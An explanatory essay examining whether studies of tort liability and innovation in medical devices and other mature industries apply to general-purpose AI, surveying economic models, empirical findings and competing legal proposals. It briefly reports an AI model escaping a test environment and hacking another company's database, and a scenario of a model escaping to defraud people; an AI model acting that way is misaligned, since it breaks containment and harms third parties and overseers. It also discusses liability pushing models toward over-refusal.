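# Does evidence on liability and innovation from mature industries apply to general-purpose AI?

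## How liability can slow or redirect innovation

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one wrongfully causes to others. The injured person enforces it by suing for damages. Economists have studied, mostly in manufacturing and medical devices, whether the threat of such lawsuits makes firms invent less or invent different things. The same question now arises for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which companies train broadly enough to serve many unrelated uses. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls American regulation of these models anemic and expects tort law to govern much of their risk by default until that changes. Judges and legislators who want to know how liability would affect AI therefore look to the older industries. Whether evidence from those industries applies to AI depends on how liability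 affects a firm's decisions.

### The rules, and what they make a firm do

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. The patient can sue. Damages normally aim to compensate the victim fully for the loss, and in egregious cases a court may add punitive damages to punish and deter. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case.

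Under negligence law, people are liable for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. A typical case is a driver who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone. The plaintiff must show that the driver owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the driver could reasonably have anticipated.

Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour whose dynamite sends rubble into you and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. Courts apply this rule mainly to unusually dangerous activities.

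Product liability applies to the makers and sellers of defective products. If a water heater bursts and floods a house, the owner must prove that the heater was defective when the firm sold it and that the defect caused the damage. Liability is strict in that the owner need not prove that anyone was careless. But when the complaint is about the design rather than one faulty unit, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is close to asking whether the firm was careful.

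Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, separates two decisions that liability rules can affect: how much care to take in an activity and how much of it to undertake. Suppose a firm runs a delivery truck, and maintenance costing $1,000 a year cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 3% to 1%, preventing $2,000 of expected harm. The firm will pay for maintenance under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, its expected cost, including damages, is $2,000 with maintenance and $3,000 without. Under negligence, the careful firm spends $1,000 on maintenance and owes no damages.

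Strict liability and negligence can lead to different decisions about whether to run the truck at all. Suppose the route earns $1,500 a year before the costs of care and accidents. Care costs $1,000, and the careful truck still causes $1,000 of expected harm, so the full cost to society is $2,000. A firm under strict liability would drop the route, while a firm under negligence would keep it because the victims bear the remaining $1,000 of harm.

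Research resembles the second decision more than the first, because a court can check whether a firm serviced its brakes but can hardly judge whether it should have spent five years inventing a better brake. Shavell's shorter *Liability for Accidents* (2008) gives research and development as an example of conduct that is difficult to write into a negligence standard. In the truck example, an invention that removed the last 1% of risk would save the firm $1,000 a year under strict liability but nothing under negligence, because a careful firm already avoids liability. On this reasoning, strict liability gives firms a stronger incentive to do safety research.

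The debate over liability usually centers on the chilling effect, a fall in innovation caused by the fear or cost of being sued. In 1990 the management scholar Michael Porter wrote that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", and many lawyers agreed. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) presents a small model that includes both the chilling effect and a push toward safety.

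### A model with two technologies

A firm sells a product that uses an old technology, O, and considers developing a new one, N. Three quantities describe each technology's prospects:

- b is its commercial value, the profit the firm expects before any lawsuits.
- r is the probability that using the product injures someone.
- H is the expected liability cost to the firm once an injury has happened. It combines the chance that the victim sues with what a suit would cost.

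Expected profit is then b − rH. Insurance does not reduce H to zero, because a suit also takes employees' time and damages the firm's reputation.

Next comes the research decision. The firm chooses an effort x, which is also the probability that the research succeeds, and pays a research cost of x²/2. With probability x it ends up with the new technology's profit, and otherwise it keeps the old one's. It therefore picks the x that maximises

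x(bN − rN·H) + (1 − x)(bO − rO·H) − x²/2.

A little more effort gains the firm the difference between the two profits and costs it x at the margin. The best choice is where the two are equal:

x = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H.

The first bracket is the gain in commercial value and the second is the gain in safety, which liability multiplies by H. If the result is zero or less, the firm does not start the project.

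Suppose the new technology is worth 0.3 more than the old one but adds 0.2 to the risk of injury. At H = 1, effort is 0.3 − (1 × 0.2) = 0.1. Effort falls to zero at H = 1.5, so at H = 2 there is no project. Now suppose the new technology is still worth 0.3 more but lowers the risk of injury by 0.1 compared with the old one. Raising H from 1 to 2 then increases effort from 0.4 to 0.5. The table shows two more cases.

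| New technology compared with the old | Effort at H = 0 | Effort at H = 1 | Effort at H = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value +0.3, risk +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | no project |
| Value +0.3, risk −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Value +0.8, risk +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value −0.05, risk −0.1 | no project | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Liability changes the direction of innovation by leading firms to shift effort from technologies that are riskier than what they already sell to safer ones. In the last row, it leads a firm to pursue a project that the market alone would not have funded, a product slightly worse commercially but less likely to hurt anyone. The model cannot determine whether total innovation rises or falls, because that depends on which kinds of ideas a firm has available.

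Liability barely affects whether a firm goes ahead with a very profitable project. In the third row, the firm persists until H reaches 4. But its effort still falls by 0.2 for each unit of H, as in the first row. Liability therefore determines whether marginal projects go ahead, while mainly reducing the effort put into very profitable ones. This matters for AI because the expected profits from the largest models are enormous.

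The formula predicts what a firm will do, but it doesn't show whether society gains. If H matched the harm to victims, stopping the project in the first row could mean the law was working as intended. In practice, H can be lower than the harm because many victims never sue, or higher because of legal costs. Shavell cites estimates that the system's administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If an injury does $1 million of harm, one victim in four sues, and a suit costs the firm $2 million in total, then H is $500,000, half of the harm.

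The formula also applies one H to both technologies, an assumption that is hard to maintain for driverless cars. Galasso and Luo expect crash lawsuits to shift from drivers to manufacturers. Because drivers and their insurers used to pay for most crashes of conventional cars, a manufacturer's expected liability costs could rise even if its driverless cars crash less often, and this could discourage a safer technology.

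The same two economists use theory in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* to identify conditions under which liability should reduce innovation overall. One is exceptionally high damages. Another is a lack of affordable safer designs, which leaves a firm nothing to redirect its effort toward. A third is unpredictable courts, which are more likely with a new technology because a jury that already knows about the accident may decide a risk was obvious even though no expert foresaw it.

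### Who stands where in the AI supply chain

The model has one firm that invents, sells and pays. AI spreads these roles over several parties.

A general-purpose model is a vast array of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer is the company that trains the model. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use software tools. A deployer builds a product on the model or puts the model to use, and a user works with that product. A third party may suffer harm without ever using the product.

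Ramakrishnan imagines an upstream developer that gives a university, the downstream deployer, a copy of its model's weights. The university carelessly adapts the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may properly be liable but the developer should not be, unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Whether or not that is right, r in this example depends on someone other than the firm that did the research.

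It also depends on how the developer grants access. Most leading developers keep the weights on servers they control, and customers use the model through a website or an interface for other companies' software. These developers can watch for suspicious requests, correct flaws and cut customers off, so they can still lower r after release. Other developers post the weights for anyone to download. People can then copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. Staged access falls between these two approaches. For example, Anthropic gave one powerful model to custodians of critical infrastructure and other selected parties before releasing it more broadly.

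Lawsuits matter most for third parties. Shavell explains that customers who can judge a product's risk will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without the threat of a lawsuit. Third parties can't put this pressure on the seller because they aren't buying the product. Some AI harms involve no customer, as when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in 2026 and hacked another company's online database.

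In Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even those it has no contract with, according to an article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare. It is unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product, because no state's courts have clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

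### When a finding transfers

A finding transfers from one industry to another if the mechanism behind it operates in both. It is not enough that both involve "innovation", because liability may have different effects on a heart monitor patent, a new AI model and a better method of stopping a model from giving out dangerous instructions.

When American states capped some malpractice damages, patenting of medical devices fell. Galasso and Luo attribute the fall mainly to demand, since doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less use for devices that help prevent mistakes. This result is weak evidence about AI unless a hospital or bank that deploys a model fears being sued over it, can tell a safer model from a less safe one, and has another supplier to turn to. The developer must also stand to gain enough from such customers to change its research.

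It can reasonably be argued that much of the evidence from mature industries applies to general-purpose AI. Brookings lists features that emerging technologies share with the early years of medical scanners and implants: risks that are hard to predict, suppliers whose inputs go into many products, and small producers that could not survive the cost of an unexpected harm. AI has all three. But the simple model, and much of the related reasoning, depends on assumptions that may not hold for general-purpose AI.

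One assumption is that the firm can pay. In the formula, H can grow without limit, but a firm cannot lose more than it owns. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) included inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit among the factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

The formula also assumes that the firm knows its added risk, r, whereas an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after outsiders have worked with it. In the earlier example, H = 2 should stop a project with a value gain of 0.3 and an added risk of 0.2. But a developer that believes the added risk is only 0.05 will go ahead with an effort of 0.2. Liability may even worsen this ignorance. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. The formula leaves out this effect because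 it assumes the firm knows r from the start.

Another assumption is that each product has one use. A water heater has a single b and r, but a general-purpose model has a different pair for tutoring, medical advice and writing software, and deployers will find uses that its developer never considered. Liability from one use could affect a decision about all of them.

Finally, suits must arrive soon enough to affect a firm's decisions. The model assumes that profits and damages come due at the same time. At a discount rate of 10% a year, damages eight years away count for less than half their face value in today's decision, and by then the AI model that caused the harm may be long out of use. Firms still have an incentive to respond, since they react to suits they expect as well as to those they have already lost, but the H in a developer's calculations can be much smaller than the sum a court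 eventually awards.

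## What studies of older industries found

Firms may respond differently to lawsuits they expect than to lawsuits they are already fighting. Fear of a future suit can lead a firm to design safer products, while a suit in progress takes money and attention and may lead the same firm to postpone its next product. Economists have studied both situations with large samples, but only in a handful of studies, most of them by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo.

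### Insurance costs and research budgets

The price of liability insurance roughly indicates how much a firm can expect to pay before anyone sues. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared liability costs with research budgets at large US manufacturers in several industries, using data from 1980 to 1984. At the sample average, liability costs raised R&D intensity, the share of sales that a firm spends on research and development, by 15%, equivalent to raising a research budget from $100 million to about $115 million at the same level of sales.

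Viscusi and Moore found that where liability costs were low or moderate, higher costs went with more research. The effect tapered off as costs rose further, and turned negative when they were very high. Their summary gives no figure for "very high", but they measured liability costs relative to sales, so the same bill can have opposite effects on two firms. Paying $10 million a year hardly matters to a company with $10 billion in sales, but it takes half the revenue of a company with $20 million in sales.

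The effect appeared more in research on products than in research on manufacturing processes. This fits a legal explanation, because American courts had become more willing to hold firms liable for defective designs.

But the correlation could also arise because research raises liability costs. Companies that do a lot of research launch unfamiliar products, which insurers may charge more to cover. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with rapid technological change or many patents had higher liability costs relative to sales. He takes this as a sign that courts dislike novelty, but it is also consistent with research raising liability costs, and he concedes that causality is difficult to sort out.

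Even economists who accept the curve disagree about whether the effect it shows is good. Galasso and Luo's review of the field cites it as evidence that product liability on average encourages investment in safety. Viscusi, writing almost two decades after the original study, is more doubtful. Customers may not have wanted to pay for the added safety, in which case some of the added research was wasted. American liability costs are also erratic. By 2008 courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million each, with so little pattern that firms could hardly use them to decide which safety investments were worth making.

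### Caps on malpractice damages

State malpractice laws allow a cleaner test than insurance costs because each law took effect on a known date. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016; final version in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, 2017), Galasso and Luo studied caps on non-economic damages, which compensate for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses.

Twenty-five states introduced or removed such caps between 1985 and 2005. Galasso and Luo used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in medical device patenting by inventors in states that changed their caps with the change over the same period in states that did not. Trends in device invention probably did not cause these changes, because most caps applied to injury suits of every kind and some ended only because a court found them unconstitutional.

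When a state had a cap, its inventors applied for about 14% fewer device patents (15% in the two economists' later review). In a typical state, with 28 such patents a year, that is about four fewer. Patent applications for measuring instruments outside medicine did not fall similarly. When Texas and Ohio dropped their caps, they gained roughly 48 and 63 device patents a year, respectively, compared with a weighted mix of similar states. In the six most inventive states that adopted a cap, patenting took five or six years to fall meaningfully behind.

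Galasso and Luo argue that weaker demand from doctors explains the fall. If so, the fall should be largest in fields where patients sue most often. They found a large fall in surgery and orthopedics, where about one doctor in five faces a malpractice claim each year, and no clear effect in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3% do.

Galasso and Luo also found no clear effect on the most valuable fifth of patents, as measured by how often later patents cited them, although the fall was steepest in the second-highest fifth. One possible explanation, based on their model, is that a cap on damages makes doctors more willing to try a device that is excellent but risky, and less willing to pay extra for one that is excellent and safe. Among the best devices these two effects can cancel out, so liability could change which breakthroughs inventors pursue without changing the number of them.

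If the demand explanation is right, a cap in one state should also reduce invention in other states, because manufacturers sell devices nationally. Galasso and Luo found almost no sign of this. They point out that doctors invent many devices themselves. About a fifth of the patents listed a licensed physician as an inventor. The effect on those patents was twice as large as on the rest, and it was statistically significant only for those patents. Part of the decline may therefore come from doctors losing interest in solving a problem of their own, rather than from manufacturers responding to their customers.

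### What happens during a lawsuit

In both studies, expected liability seems, on balance, to have been associated with more research. Actual lawsuits had a different effect on new products. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. The figures here are from that working paper, and the final article was published in 2026 in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*.

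American firms must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell most medical devices. Galasso and Luo used these applications to record which types of new device each firm tried to introduce each year. They combined this record with data on mass litigation, in which federal courts assign similar suits from around the country to a single judge. Their sample included 45 firms and about 215,000 suits, all against 16 of those firms.

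In a year without litigation, a firm had a 37% chance of filing at least one application for the type of device involved. During litigation, that chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40%. Over a typical mass litigation, which lasts around seven years, a firm would on average file in about 1.5 of those years, compared with 2.6 without litigation.

Applications fell soon after the suits began, stayed low throughout the litigation, and started to recover around the second year after it ended. Losing in court doesn't seem to explain the fall, which did not differ measurably by outcome. Defendants won about 21% of the mass litigations and lost 8%, and many of the others settled. The time needed to design something safer doesn't seem to fully explain the fall either, because even firms in the longest litigations did not recover before the litigation ended.

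Firms appear to wait for lawsuits to finish before redesigning their products. Lawyers advise them to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because the plaintiff may present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that this worry is real. If so, litigation delays some of the improvements that liability is supposed to encourage, and a faster court process would reduce the harm to innovation without reducing what victims receive.

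The delay mainly affected the device that patients were suing over and similar devices. The table shows how a defendant's yearly chance of filing an application changed, using a hip implant as the example.

| Where the defendant might bring out a new device | Change during litigation |
|---|---|
| The same type of hip implant | −15 percentage points |
| Other hip implants | −2 points (not statistically significant) |
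| Other orthopedic treatment devices | no change |
| Elsewhere in orthopedics | +5 points |
| Outside orthopedics | +1 point (not statistically significant) |

The rise elsewhere in orthopedics suggests that firms moved some of their effort rather than cutting it. Competitors that sold the same type of device but had not been sued also reduced their effort on that type, by about half as much, but not on other types. Galasso and Luo conclude that fears of a widespread chilling effect have little support in this industry.

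The 40% figure is uncertain for two reasons. Mass litigation is rare and affected only 28 of the 2,089 device types in the data. The estimated effect also fell by half, and was only weakly significant, when Galasso and Luo compared litigated devices only with the same firm's most similar products in the same year.

### Hidden injury reports and approved designs

Something else may have caused both the lawsuits and the fall in new products. Bad press about a device, for example, could both attract lawyers and put off buyers. Galasso and Luo looked for cases where the number of suits changed for reasons unrelated to the device, and found two in the history of the FDA.

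Medical device manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports in a searchable database. In the 1990s, the about 15 people who reviewed the reports could not keep up, so the agency let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead. The summaries did not fit the public database's format, and the FDA never released them. About 5.8 million reports went into this separate system between 1999 and 2019, when the FDA closed it after a news organisation revealed its existence.

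Published reports made lawsuits more likely, and hidden ones had no effect. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for promising cases, which would explain the difference. The threat of liability therefore depends on someone recording injuries where outsiders can see them, and this gives firms a motive for secrecy. Ramakrishnan raises the same concern about AI developers. However, device makers do not seem to have exploited the hidden system much. Products with more deaths and serious injuries had fewer hidden reports, partly because FDA rules kept deaths and some serious injuries out of that system. People in the industry also described the hidden system as a way to save paperwork.

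The second case was the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. The Court held that once a device has passed the FDA's most demanding review, patients cannot use state law to challenge the features the agency reviewed. Lawyers call this federal preemption. The review covers the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers. Patients could still sue over most devices, which go through a quicker procedure in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

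After the ruling, the yearly chance of litigation over the fully reviewed devices fell by about 3 percentage points relative to other high-risk devices. The link between litigation and fewer new products also disappeared for these devices. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining suits mostly concerned manufacturing faults. A suit over how a pacemaker was assembled gives a firm less reason to hold back a new design than a suit over how it was designed.

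Both cases support the claim that lawsuits reduce new product applications, but they can't be used to measure the size of the effect. Taken literally, the estimates imply that litigation lowers the chance of an application by between 109 and 353 percentage points, which is impossible because the chance is only 37% to begin with. Galasso and Luo treat the larger numbers as a sign that their main estimate may be too low. It seems safer to use these numbers only as evidence of the effect's direction.

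The history of preemption also complicates the malpractice study. Galasso and Luo argued that caps worked through doctors, partly because federal law already protected device makers from state lawsuits. But as they explain in a later paper, the scope of this protection was uncertain until 2008, and it did not cover devices approved by the quicker procedure. Since most caps applied to all injury suits, they may have reduced manufacturers' liability too. The strong effect in orthopedics doesn't show whose liability mattered, because makers of orthopedic implants also face a high risk of product suits. Under either explanation, less liability went with less patenting, which is the opposite of a chilling effect. But it is less certain whether the finding bears on the liability of AI deployers, who correspond to the doctors, or of developers, who correspond to the device makers.

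### Did the devices get safer?

Defendants delayed new products during litigation but continued their research. Their patenting did not fall and may have risen, although matching patents to the devices in a lawsuit is imprecise. Galasso and Luo searched patent titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "reliable" and "failure", and found that safety inventions made up a larger share of patents during litigation. The share returned to its earlier level once the suits ended.

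Devices that firms introduced during litigation led to fewer reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions than earlier devices, and those introduced afterwards led to fewer still. Injuries and deaths also made up a smaller share of the reports. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many patients used each device, and a product that sells badly after a scandal will produce fewer reports even if it is no safer. The share of serious reports avoids that problem, but it can mislead if doctors stop using a notorious type of device on their sickest patients.

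The clearest evidence of a shift toward safety comes from CT scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into detailed images of the body. In October 2009 the FDA warned that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had set up the scanner wrongly. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, which had used scanners from GE and Toshiba. It concluded in 2010 that the two manufacturers had not broken its rules.

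Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents for controlling or shielding against radiation with other patents for the same kinds of imaging equipment. From 2010 the safety patents rose by about 110% relative to the others. Some of this rise could come from firms moving researchers from other imaging work to radiation safety, which would exaggerate the difference. The rise was between 56% and 87% relative to more distant medical technologies, and 36% in the strictest comparison, which excluded every firm that patented in both groups.

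The five largest manufacturers increased their safety patenting by 280%, compared with 110% for smaller firms and individual inventors. Some of the new features were simple, such as a warning when the radiation dose passes a set limit. A more ambitious one was iterative reconstruction, in which a computer starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step. This can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known of the method since the 1970s but set it aside because it took about 45 minutes to process one slice of an image, while the standard method took 30 seconds. Even on modern computers it was slower than the standard method, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to the images.

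Customers were now willing to accept those drawbacks. Doctors ordered about 20% fewer high-radiation scans than the trend in other scans predicted, yet hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. In the earlier formula, b, the commercial value of a safer scanner, went up. Liability may have contributed, since hospitals want to avoid suits over accidents. But because no liability rule had changed, the study is evidence about the effects of publicity and customers' fear more than the effects of courts.

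GE, whose scanners were at the centre of the scandal, was among the first to offer iterative reconstruction, in 2010. A device maker facing mass litigation would more likely have waited. Galasso and Luo note that the scandal caused little disruption inside the firms, because news reports blamed hospital staff from the start and the FDA soon agreed. The manufacturers also already had a safer technology to which they could redirect their effort.

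### Which firms and which harms

Most of this evidence comes from big companies. Viscusi and Moore studied large manufacturers, and the 45 firms in the litigation study include Johnson & Johnson and GE. Smaller device makers enter that study only after one of the 45 bought them. Firms in such a sample can pay for seven years of litigation and keep their laboratories running, so it is not surprising that the damage stays in one product line. The malpractice study is a partial exception because it counts patents by inventors of every kind, and its result holds when the ten largest patent holders are excluded.

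Liability did more damage where it was large relative to what a firm could earn. Galasso and Luo link the exit of vaccine producers in the 1970s and 1980s to their limited ability to profit from their inventions. Congress later limited liability for vaccines and for older small aircraft. Galasso and Luo also found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when lawsuits reached a raw-material supplier that earned very little from implants. These cases fit the falling part of Viscusi and Moore's curve. Galasso and Luo still judge that American product liability does not generally cause a substantial reduction in investment in innovation, but they acknowledge that most of the large-sample evidence comes from a single industry.

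The medical device industry is also closely regulated. The FDA reviewed most of the devices before patients used them, published many of the injury reports that lawyers relied on, and after 2008 its approval protected some designs from lawsuits. The device studies therefore measure the effect of liability alongside a regulator. Liability alone might deter less, because lawyers would find fewer cases, or it might be harder on firms, because no official approval would protect them.

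Patents and product applications also don't show whether people are better off. Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd of tort reforms between 1981 and 2000, including the same kind of damage caps that reduced device patenting. States that adopted the reforms had about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths outside traffic over the two decades. Viscusi takes this to mean that less liability makes people safer. The study does not contradict Galasso and Luo's, since accidental deaths depend on much more than new medical devices. But a 14% fall in patents does not imply an equal loss to patients.

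The medical studies also concern injuries that the legal system handles fairly well. A patient whose artificial hip fails knows that something went wrong, and hospital records show who made the hip. Lawyers can find thousands of people with the same implant and combine their cases. None of these studies covers harm spread across so many people that nobody loses enough to sue, or harm that victims cannot trace to a particular product.

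## Three views on whether the older findings apply to AI

Nearly everyone who writes about AI liability agrees that the threat of lawsuits changes what companies do, but they disagree about how AI companies would respond. Some legal scholars expect developers to build safer models, much as medical device makers put more of their patents into safety while patients were suing them. Some policy analysts and investors expect developers to withdraw useful products instead. Others expect developers to do too little, because no court can make a company pay for the worst harms AI might cause.

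### Liability would push AI toward safety

Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, as an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting. He sees a gap in negligence law. If a driver runs someone over in an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI. Suppose a company runs all the standard safety tests, and a criminal then gets around the model's safeguards to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

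Under strict liability the company would pay, so it would have a reason to ask whether the standard tests were good enough and to hold the model back if they were not. Weil thinks this matters more for AI than for most products because nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe. Following best practice may not protect anyone, and a regulator can't require a method that nobody has developed. This applies Shavell's argument about safety research to a field where much of that research still has to be done.

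Weil responds to worries about innovation by arguing that liability would stop only the projects that ought to be stopped. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $2 billion and has a 5% chance of doing $10 billion of harm to third parties. The expected liability is $500 million, so the developer releases the model and perhaps charges a little more for it. If the chance of harm were 25%, the expected liability would be $2.5 billion, and the developer would wait until it had made the model safer.

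This reasoning works if developers collect most of the benefits of what they build, but Ramakrishnan objects that they don't. Suppose the riskier model would also be worth $5 billion to people who never pay the developer for it. The total benefit is then $7 billion against $2.5 billion of expected harm, and strict liability still stops the project. Weil would make up the difference with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because much of the benefit would be lost in individual answers. For example, a user might ask what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse too often, however large its grants are. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and Ramakrishnan thinks running one would take great expertise.

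One way round this problem is to limit strict liability to disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, for example when their AI helps someone develop a bioweapon. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care with such dangers. The bill would not cover ordinary medical questions. But it would cover the harms that developers are least able to pay for, which is why Weil would add punitive damages for near misses.

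Other scholars would rely on existing product liability law. In Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, John Villasenor argues that courts have generally coped well with new technologies since the mid-twentieth century. He imagines a system that reads MRI scans but is unreliable on low-resolution images. If the maker doesn't warn hospitals and a patient is misdiagnosed, the existing law on failure to warn covers the case. If the system keeps learning after the sale and gets worse at spotting some abnormalities, the patient can claim a design defect. Villasenor would not let the maker blame the algorithm for changing by itself, since the maker will have advertised its ability to learn. Microsoft helps fund the Brookings initiative behind the paper, though the paper's conclusion hardly favours AI companies.

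Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, expects the law to adapt to AI as it adapted to earlier products. In the nineteenth century, people injured by a product could usually sue only the party that had sold it to them. Cars put many more people in danger, and in *MacPherson v. Buick* a court allowed negligence claims against the manufacturer as well. With mass production, customers could no longer see how products were made, and courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defects. When people later sued over the designs of complicated products, most courts went back to weighing a design's risks against its benefits.

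She also thinks lawsuits reveal information. The FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and the Supreme Court has credited private suits with uncovering hazards the agency did not know about. For AI, she would combine such suits with a safety review before release, as American law does for drugs.

This history is good evidence that judges can revise the rules when technology changes. It is weaker evidence about innovation, since a court can handle a case sensibly while the industry around it shrinks. Most of Villasenor's examples are also products that do one job. A jury can decide whether the maker of a tool that reads scans should have warned about image resolution, but would find it much harder to decide what warning should come with a model that reads scans, writes software and gives legal advice. The device studies support the safety prediction more directly, although the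 firms in those studies knew which product had injured people.

If Weil is right, developers will spend more on safety, charge slightly higher prices and sometimes delay a dangerous model, but the pace of progress will barely change. Start-ups will have to cover the risks they create, probably through insurance, and insurers will want to examine a model before setting a premium. Start-ups that use another company's model will also need to agree in their contracts who pays for which harms. Weil expects some problems to remain. Nobody could sue over election interference, for example, and companies would still do too little safety research because their competitors share the benefits. He also accepts that some developers might move to countries with weaker rules.

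### AI would make the chilling effect worse

The policy analyst Dean Ball draws the opposite lesson from the same legal history. In early 2025, he argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that America's most innovative technologies very often have limited liability. He listed Covid vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media, all of which have some form of legal waiver. He added that ride-sharing companies designed their businesses partly to avoid liability.

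Ball's most important example is software. Software companies never received a general exemption from liability, but they were hard to sue for other reasons. Most tort claims concern physical harm, which code rarely causes directly. Lawyers struggled to define careful programming, and customers had to accept contracts in which the company disclaimed responsibility. In Ball's view, this protection was weakening even before AI. For example, after some Snap users crashed, the company faced liability over a filter that displayed how fast they were travelling. He fears that AI will remove the remaining protection and bring down the industry that has driven American growth for two decades.

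In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Ball argues that the expansion of product liability in the mid-twentieth century drove up insurance costs instead of starting the "race to the top" on safety that the judges and scholars behind it had hoped for. Malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Towns that could no longer get insurance removed diving boards from their swimming pools, and many vaccine companies closed or left the American market. New products were especially hard to insure because they had no accident record. Ball sees the same hope in today's arguments for AI liability.

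Ball admits that the evidence on how many lives strict liability saved is mixed. He also corrected his essay, which had overlooked the shift from strict liability for design defects toward a test closer to negligence. Later in 2025 he wrote that reforms since the 1980s seem to have made the tort system more predictable. An AI company sued today would therefore face milder rules than those that caused much of the damage he describes.

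*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a narrower argument about misuse by customers. Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people. (The OpenAI model that hacked another company in 2026 came close to this.) He objects to suing the developer when a customer uses the model for fraud. The victims of a telephone scam can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball expects AI to become a similar platform, with most other technology built on it.

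Ball illustrates the point with a thought experiment in which humans are still little more than apes, and someone discovers a spring whose water gives people full human intelligence. The discoverer fences off the spring and sells the water. Ball asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone ever does with human intelligence. Courts usually limit liability to harm the defendant could reasonably foresee, but this limit would not help the seller much, because intelligence plays a part in everything people do.

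The thought experiment is a good argument against strict liability for all misuse, but a weaker one against negligence, which the proposals Ball was criticising relied on. Under negligence, the seller would pay only if it had failed to take a reasonable precaution. Ball replies that in practice the difference may disappear. A company that releases a model's weights will have less control than one that keeps them, so a lawyer can always name a precaution that the company did not take. Lawyers also prefer to sue rich defendants. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on models from the American developer Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whether or not it was much to blame.

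Ball points out that many platforms, such as phone and power companies, are also among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country. An AI developer that wants their protection from liability should therefore expect something like their obligations. Ball partly accepts this bargain. Under his proposal, developers could volunteer for yearly audits by government-licensed private bodies, and in return nobody could sue them over misuse by others. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose the protection.

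Investors and industry groups worry most about start-ups. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warns that legal risk could create a "liability cartel", in which only companies that can afford to fight many lawsuits stay in the market. A large technology company may have hundreds of lawyers, while many start-ups have none, so even a weak claim takes up the founders' time. a16z wants courts to presume that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce, and it wants lawmakers to consider caps on damages. The firm has a financial interest in these rules because it invests in start-ups, and it says its funds need a healthy AI market for 10 to 20 years.

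Engine's *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* adds that most start-ups build on models that other companies trained. If those companies have to pay when others misuse their models, they may raise their prices or stop releasing models openly, which would hurt start-ups even if no one sued them. Engine advocates for start-ups, so it too is arguing for its own side. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, also expects large firms to gain, and worries that special penalties for AI would keep worse human decisions in place. An employer can test and correct a biased hiring algorithm more easily than a biased manager.

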